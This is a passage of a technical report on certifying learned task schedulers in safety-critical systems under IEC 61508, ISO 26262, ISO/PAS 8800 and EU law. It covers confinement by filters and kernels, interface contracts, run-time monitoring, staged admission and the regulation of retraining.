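A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will replace this informal advice with requirements, guidance and worked examples. Experts on AI and functional safety are writing it together. Work on the first part began in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's project register. Comments on a committee draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, so that part still needs further approval.

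DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as covering AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. These correspond roughly to proving the trained model, confining it, and learning offline. Teams will have to use the specification alongside existing safety standards, so a kernel would still have to meet IEC 61508. Until the series appears, teams have to build their own case. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) likewise advises "alternative safety arguments" where AI methods do not match those in the standards.

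### Cars: freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the label QM (quality management) for software that needs no Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Cars increasingly run software with very different safety levels on one computer. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ASIL D braking, ASIL B perception and QM entertainment on shared hardware.

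ISO 26262 allows components with different automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) to coexist in a system if they have freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. Otherwise, every component has to meet the highest ASIL among them. The standard's guidance groups the faults that can cause interference under timing and execution, memory, and the exchange of information. Timing faults include blocked execution, deadlock and incorrect allocation of execution time.

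A bad scheduler causes incorrect allocation of execution time, so a learned policy that divides a core between braking and entertainment would have to meet ASIL D. If the policy only orders tasks inside the entertainment partition, it can stay at QM, provided that an ASIL D kernel enforces the partition's time budget.

### Splitting a requirement between the model and its filter

ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a safety requirement between independent components, a method called ASIL decomposition. They can split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Each component must meet the original requirement on its own, and the team must show that no single fault can make both fail.

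For a confined scheduler, the useful split is ASIL D and QM. If task A must finish within 10 ms, for example, the filter and the kernel's budgets enforce the deadline at ASIL D, and the model proposes an order at QM. This design fits the standard, under which the safety mechanism should get the higher grade when engineers split a requirement between a function and the mechanism that guards it. A theorem that the deadline holds for any model output would be strong evidence for the ASIL D part, because it would show that the filter does not depend on the model.

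Splitting an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements, each met by a separate neural network, is much less convincing. Networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so a team would struggle to show that they fail independently.

IEC 61508 has a comparable rule. According to the *Rationale* in a manual from the chipmaker Microchip, combining elements can raise their systematic capability, the SIL their development process supports, by one level, up to SIL 3. This would not raise an unassessed model's capability very far, so in industry too the filter has to meet the safety requirement. EASA's guidance for aviation is stricter and allows no reduction for items inside a machine-learning constituent.

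### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends automotive safety work to AI. It covers requirements for AI components, training data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring after release. It also covers output insufficiencies, where a model produces a harmful output even though its code and hardware work as intended. ISO 26262 handles this kind of failure poorly because it focuses on faults.

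If a network ranks task B above task A and A misses its deadline, the network has an output insufficiency. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the development team would have to analyse when this can happen and show that it has reduced the risk enough. A proof that the network always ranks A first when A has too little slack to wait would be good evidence. However, the specification was written mainly with uses such as perception in mind, and a team applying it to a scheduler would have few precedents.

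### Operating systems with safety certificates

Several conventional operating systems can already provide the verified part of such a design. SYSGO's *RTOS Safety* describes PikeOS, a commercial partitioning kernel, as pre-certified up to ASIL D and SIL 4. QNX, another commercial system, has an ASIL D version. SAFERTOS, a small real-time kernel, is pre-certified to SIL 3, according to High Integrity Systems' *SAFERTOS® Pre-Certified to IEC 61508 SIL3*.

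Linux has reached lower grades, such as the ASIL B certification that Red Hat announced in 2025 for its In-Vehicle Operating System. That year, safety engineers also discussed a "baseline safety assessment" of a Linux-based system to SIL 3 and ASIL D, but a baseline assessment is not a certificate for a finished safety function. One engineer asked whether most of such an assessment could be reused for a different function. Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, replied that ideally it could, but that the most obvious way to do this conflicts with assumptions that users of IEC 61508 "hold dear".

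None of these certificates would automatically cover a learned scheduler. Under CASS, assessors must check that the configuration in use matches the certified one. Loading a new sched_ext policy into a certified Linux kernel would change how it schedules tasks, so it would require a new assessment unless the certificate already allowed for such policies. Running the learned scheduler in a guest system inside one partition of a certified kernel would be easier.

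### Railways and medical devices

The European railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, was stricter than IEC 61508. It marked AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as not recommended for all four SILs. It also listed the "safety bag", an independent monitor that keeps the main computer from entering an unsafe state. The safety bag is close to the Simplex design. A railway supplier would have the best chance of certification with a policy that schedules passenger information or diagnostics and is isolated from the software that controls signals or brakes.

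IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes, from A, where a failure cannot cause injury, to C, where it could kill or seriously injure someone. Each part of a system inherits the system's class unless the manufacturer justifies a lower one by segregating that part. In an infusion pump, a segregated learned policy that only ordered the tasks that draw graphs and upload records might qualify for a lower class, but it would belong to Class C if it also decided when the dosing task ran.

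### When EU law treats the module as a safety component

The EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI safety component is high-risk if its product falls under listed EU product laws and requires assessment by an outside body. For example, a learned scheduler in a lift that could delay the emergency brake would meet the definition of a safety component, even if nobody designed it as a safety device. If an any-output theorem shows that no output of a confined policy can cause such a delay, the manufacturer has a good argument that the policy does not meet the definition.

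The Act originally applied these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. For cars, trains and aircraft, the requirements will come mostly through each sector's own legislation.

Code produced by offline learning is harder to classify. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introductory text excludes those that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". A short scheduling program written by a language model infers nothing while it runs, but its rules were not defined solely by people. It should count as ordinary software, because how a program behaves is a better guide than how it was written.

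Makers of industrial robots and presses must comply with the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. The regulation includes software among safety components. It also requires an outside body to assess systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A policy that learns in service and schedules a press's stopping task could fall under this rule. A frozen network does not evolve after installation, but the wording could be read to cover it because training shaped its behaviour. A model that only ranks soft tasks ensures no safety function, so the rule should not apply to it, whether it is frozen or still learning.

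### Which sectors would admit a confined policy

Existing rules leave room for a confined policy in every sector, but mostly for work that is not safety-related.

| Sector | Most realistic function today | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Ranking logging, display or optimisation tasks beside a SIL 3 function | Independence of all shared resources |
| Cars | Scheduling QM tasks, or proposing an order that an ASIL D filter checks | Freedom from interference and, for the second use, a valid decomposition |
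| Railways | Scheduling passenger information or diagnostics | Isolation from signalling and braking |
| Medical devices | Scheduling displays and record-keeping | Segregation from higher-class software |
| Aviation | Ranking soft tasks in a low-criticality partition | Partitioning, and an authority willing to accept the training method |

The car industry offers the best route for a model that influences hard tasks, because engineers can already use decomposition to put the whole safety requirement on the filter. They would still have to convince the assessor that no shared fault could defeat both the model and the filter. The most obvious source of such a fault is the processor they share. If inference can slow the filter by filling a cache or saturating memory, the two are not independent, and the argument for assigning the model QM fails.

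## Integrating, monitoring and updating an admitted module

A proof about a confined policy depends on assumptions about execution times, memory protection and the kernel that runs the policy. The system integrator, the team that combines the kernel, the learned policy and the application tasks into one product, must ensure that these assumptions hold for as long as the product is in service.

Suppose the module in the three-task example ranks the soft tasks and, in each 20 ms cycle, chooses whether they run late (14 to 20 ms) or early (3 to 8 ms and 19 to 20 ms). In the early timetable, task B runs from 8 to 10 ms and from 13 to 19 ms, so it finishes 1 ms before its deadline, and the model cannot use that last millisecond. To prevent starvation, the kernel gives every waiting soft task one turn of up to 2 ms in each round, and the model decides only the order of those turns.

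### The interface contract

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing the boundary of a learned component as a contract that lists the conditions under which the component should work and the properties its outputs should have. The paper is about large models in vehicles and robots, but this form of contract suits a scheduler too. The default in the scheduler's contract is to serve soft tasks in a fixed order and use the late timetable.

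| Term | Value in the example | Kernel's response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | For each of up to seven soft tasks, a queue length from 0 to 255 and a waiting time from 0 to 100 ms | Skip inference and use the default |
| Age of inputs | At most 1 ms when inference starts | Skip inference and use the default |
| Outputs | An order for the waiting tasks and a timetable, or "no answer" | Discard the whole answer and use the default |
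| Processor time | 1 ms in every 10 | Stop the module until its next period |
| Memory | Read-only weights, a fixed working area, and one buffer each for input and output | Stop the module and report a fault |
| Latest time for an answer | 3 ms into the cycle, when the two timetables first differ | Use the late timetable for this cycle |

The limit of seven soft tasks comes from the starvation bound of 100 ms. A task may go first in one round and last in the next, so with seven tasks it can wait through 12 turns by other tasks, or 24 ms of soft time. A 100 ms window contains only 25 ms of soft time if it starts just after an early cycle's soft time ends and its last cycle is a late one. Seven tasks therefore meet the bound, but an eighth could break it. Seven tasks and two timetables also allow only 10,080 complete answers, so testers can run every one through the filter.

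The kernel should copy the module's answer into its own memory before checking it. Otherwise a faulty module could change the answer after the kernel checks it but before the kernel uses it.

The contract must also specify what each input means. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) requires inputs to be prepared the same way in training, qualification and flight, because properties verified during qualification may otherwise fail. If a kernel update switched waiting times from milliseconds to microseconds, the range check would catch most of the new values, but a wait of 50 microseconds would pass and the module would read it as 50 ms.

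### Which parts need the high assurance level

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain how an aviation standard for run-time assurance assigns assurance levels. Engineers first work out which level the complex function would need on its own. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must then all meet that level, even if it is the strictest in aviation.

The monitor and fallback need a high integrity level because their failures become the system's failures. Suppose task A stops a press at SIL 3, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the model proposes a harmful schedule once an hour and the monitor misses one in a thousand, the press fails dangerously about every 1,000 hours. A perfect monitor would not help if the fallback were faulty. The policy can have a lower level because no claim about hard tasks relies on its answers.

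This allocation works only if a fault in the policy cannot also disable its guards. The filter needs its own memory and a processor budget that inference cannot use up, and it must not rely on the model's predictions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own control system, argues that a model's confidence in its answer cannot serve as an independent check because it shares all the model's blind spots. It also calls for a checker that differs from the model in both function and implementation, since identical copies of a program contain the same faults. For the same reason, a team that uses a language model to write a scheduling policy should not have the same model write the filter's specification.

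Nagarajan and colleagues also require that, wherever the complex function operates, engineers have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, engineers must fill the gap or forbid operation. In the three-task system, one such gap occurs when an operator loads a new hard task, because the verified timetables do not yet include it. The module should stay off until the new timetables are in force.

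A fallback that rarely runs can also develop a fault that nobody notices. To check for such faults, the kernel can force the fallback to run instead of the model for one cycle a minute, or 1 cycle in 3,000.

### An assurance argument for the three-task example

An assurance argument connects each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. The last column below gives the in-service check for each assumption.

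| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes within 3 ms of its release and B within 19 ms | Response-time proof for both timetables | A needs at most 2 ms and B at most 8 ms, including interference | The kernel times every job and locks the late timetable after any overrun |
| No answer from the model can delay A or B further | Any-output theorem about the filter | The filter in memory is the verified binary | The boot loader checks its signature, and a background task recomputes its checksum |
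| Inference takes at most 1 ms in every 10 | Proof that the kernel enforces budgets | The timer interrupts on time | A second hardware timer compares intervals |
| The module cannot change other memory | Isolation proof | The protection registers hold the values used in the proof | The kernel reads the registers back every second |
| The fallback can take over safely | Hand-over proof | A switch takes at most 0.2 ms | The kernel times the forced switch each minute |
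| Every ready soft task starts within 100 ms | Proof about the round rule | At most seven soft tasks, with turns of at most 2 ms | The kernel refuses an eighth task and cuts off long turns |

The first check can act before any deadline passes. In the early timetable, A, B and inference share the last 12 ms of the cycle. If A and B both run 10% over their assumed times, they need 2.2 and 8.8 ms, which with 1 ms for inference adds up to exactly 12 ms. An overrun of this size therefore uses up the reserve without making B late, and the kernel can choose the late timetable for the next cycle. A sudden overrun of 30% would still cause a missed deadline, and no check that measures jobs after they run could prevent it.

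Recent research ties such checks to the written argument. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a monitor to each assumption and marking the claim as reopened when the assumption fails. So far they have built only the design stage, which regenerates parts of the argument when verification results change, and tried it on an illustrative example, a robot that inspects nuclear stores. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a broader move towards "continuous recertification" in safety-critical fields. One of its examples is SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike the training data.

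### What each change invalidates

Retraining, a kernel patch and a new chip affect different parts of the argument.

| Change | What the team must redo | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in a network of the same shape | Theorems about the trained model and tests of its performance | Filter, budget, isolation and response-time proofs |
| Kernel patch | Proofs of the changed functions and everything that relies on them, the match between source and binary, and execution times | Theorems about the weights, if the inputs keep their meaning |
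| New chip with the same instruction set | Execution times, interference, switching time and the assumptions about protection hardware | Proofs about source code, and theorems about a network that uses only integers |
| New soft task | Starvation bound, interference with A and B, and performance tests | Proofs of the filter and the kernel |

A new chip might leave the proofs intact but change which timetables are safe. If A and B run 1.34 times slower because of memory interference, B needs 10.7 ms and A needs 2.7 ms. In the early timetable, B would finish at 22.4 ms and miss its deadline. In the late one, it would still finish by 18.8 ms, even if inference slowed by the same factor. The integrator could ship the new chip with only the late timetable and keep using the model for its other function, ranking soft tasks.

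Kernel patches are harder to judge. A patch to an unrelated driver can move the scheduler's code in memory and change which parts of it compete for the same cache lines. The old execution-time bound may then no longer hold, even if every function is still correct. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain, then planning a new proof, simulation or manual review for those that are invalid or uncertain. They also attach to each claim an estimate of the effort needed to replace its evidence. After a driver patch, an execution-time claim is uncertain until the team reruns the analysis.

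Zheng and colleagues hope that updates preserving a component's contract will need only local checks. Identifying such updates matters because, according to a survey they cite, current methods tend to overestimate how much a change affects and rely mostly on manual work. Their paper is a research agenda, and it lists the rules for identifying these updates as an open problem.

### Installing and recording versions

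Each model should come in a signed package that lists its version, its contract, and the kernel and chip the evidence covers. The loader refuses a package that does not match the machine. A signature proves who released the model and that nobody has altered it since, but an old model with a known fault also has a valid signature. The device needs a counter that only goes up so that nobody can reinstall a withdrawn version.

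A package that contains only weights cannot delay a hard task, even if the weights are bad, so its installer can have a lower assurance level than the filter and the timetables. If the package can also replace the filter or the timetables, the installer needs the same level as they do.

During an update, several programs need the same memory in turn. Communications software receives the new weights, validation software checks them, and the module reads them. *Reconfiguring System-Level Protection Through Bounded Delegation in RISC-V MCUs* (2026) studies this kind of hand-over on small processors. On the commercial chips that Cunha, Martins and colleagues surveyed, hardware can restrict which programs change a memory-protection rule, but not what the new rule may cover. A program with permission to adjust one buffer's rule could therefore extend it over another program's memory.

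The design gives every rule an owner. Trusted firmware keeps a rule covering the whole buffer and gives the validation software a rule covering part of it. The validation software can then grant or revoke access within that part, or pass on some of its authority. Before a new address range takes effect, the hardware compares it with the active rules. It rejects a range that overlaps another owner's rule unless the requester already owns a rule that covers the whole range.

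In a test with eight rules on a programmable chip, the added circuitry increased logic use by 7.1% and did not slow ordinary memory access. Changing the rules directly took 89.5% less time than going through a hypervisor and 94.6% less than going through trusted firmware.

The integrator still has some work to do. The hardware rejects a bad rule change without reporting it, so the installer must read the rule back. Software must also stop any transfers in progress before it hands over a buffer. Memory that no active rule covers is open to any program that claims it. The design limits authority over memory but not over processor time, so the kernel's budgets are still needed.

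To replay a decision, investigators need the inputs exactly as the model received them, the model's version, its answer, the filter's verdict and the time. Each record fits in about 32 bytes. At 100 decisions a second, an hour of records takes 11.5 megabytes, so the device can keep the last few hours and preserve them when an alarm occurs. Replaying a sample of decisions on another computer also tests repeatability. If an integer network gives a different answer on replay, either the hardware or the record is faulty.

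### Staged admission

A new model should first run in shadow mode, where the kernel runs inference and logs the model's answers but uses the default. Inference must use its real time budget during this stage, or the timing measurements will not apply later. Three million decisions without an illegal answer support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate of illegal answers is below one in a million. One machine makes that many decisions in a little over eight hours. However, the calculation assumes that decisions are independent, and eight hours of one steady workload provide much weaker evidence, so the trial should include start-up, overload and faults.

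Shadow running cannot show how the model's decisions change the workload, so in the second stage the model ranks soft tasks on a few machines while similar machines keep the default for comparison. The model should choose timetables only after this stage. Zheng and colleagues describe the principle as separating capability from authority, meaning that the same model can have more or less control depending on the evidence for it.

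Before the first stage begins, the team should prove that hard deadlines will be met even under the widest authority the module may be given. Moving to the next stage then changes only one kernel setting and needs no new proof. This also guards against the common mistake of treating a good record in ranking soft tasks as evidence that the module can safely choose timetables.

### When to withdraw a model

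Some events should switch the model off at once, including an attempt to write outside its memory, a failed checksum and any overrun by a hard task. After an overrun, the claim about deadlines also needs to be re-examined, even though the model is off. If the forced test of the fallback fails, the machine has lost its protection and should move to a safe state, for example by stopping the press.

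Other signs should be counted over a period. If a check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each decision, and one alarm is enough to turn the model off, this would happen about every 2.8 hours at 100 decisions a second. A better rule might remove the model if more than 1% of its answers in an hour are late, or if soft tasks wait longer than on the comparison machines for a full day. A person should decide when a withdrawn model returns, and it should go through shadow mode again. If the fault is in the weights, every machine with that version has it, so the model should be withdrawn from all of them.

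*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) presents a more gradual method. It raises confidence in a claim after a period without violations and promptly lowers it when a violation occurs. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated it in simulation on a driving function that detects construction cones. The method would work well for claims about soft tasks but is less suitable for hard deadlines, because a single job that exceeds its bound disproves the bound.

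### Whether frequent retraining can fit certification

The main difficulty with updates is that each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that a company may use data from service to train a new version, but that this requirement limits how often it can update. Operating experience with one version also may not count for the next. Performance can also decline gradually. If a team compares each release only with the one before and accepts a loss of 1%, ten releases can lose almost 10%. The comparison should always include a fixed reference, such as the conventional policy.

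Supporters reply that the architecture can remove most of this work. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists as a benefit of run-time assurance that it may be possible to upgrade the unassured function after certification with few changes to the approval. An any-output theorem supports the same argument mathematically, because it does not depend on the weights. The FAA roadmap also allows some flexibility, calling for "sufficient and proportional strategies to assure the safety of a revision".

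Medical regulation provides the best precedent. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to a device's AI software. According to the National Law Review, an approved plan can authorise both the device and its future modifications. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new submission.

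A plan for the scheduler could allow new weights while keeping the network's architecture, inputs and permitted outputs unchanged. It would specify the tests each version must pass, the baseline for comparison and the conditions for reverting to an earlier version. New inputs or wider authority would need new approval. The maker would have to persuade its own regulator to accept such a plan, since the FDA's guidance applies only to medical devices.

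With such a plan, monthly or even weekly retraining seems reasonable for a model that only affects soft tasks or chooses between verified timetables. Retraining that often is much harder to justify when a hard deadline depends on a theorem about the weights. A verifier might redo the proof overnight, but people would still have to review any property that failed, and a regulator would have to accept an automated result for each release.

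Learning on the device, which EASA's proposal bars, is harder still. The FAA considers it a research topic because nobody can qualify each version before use. The any-output theorem would still protect the hard tasks. But the model's performance tests would have been run on weights the device no longer uses, and investigators could replay a decision only if the device had saved the weights it was using at the time.
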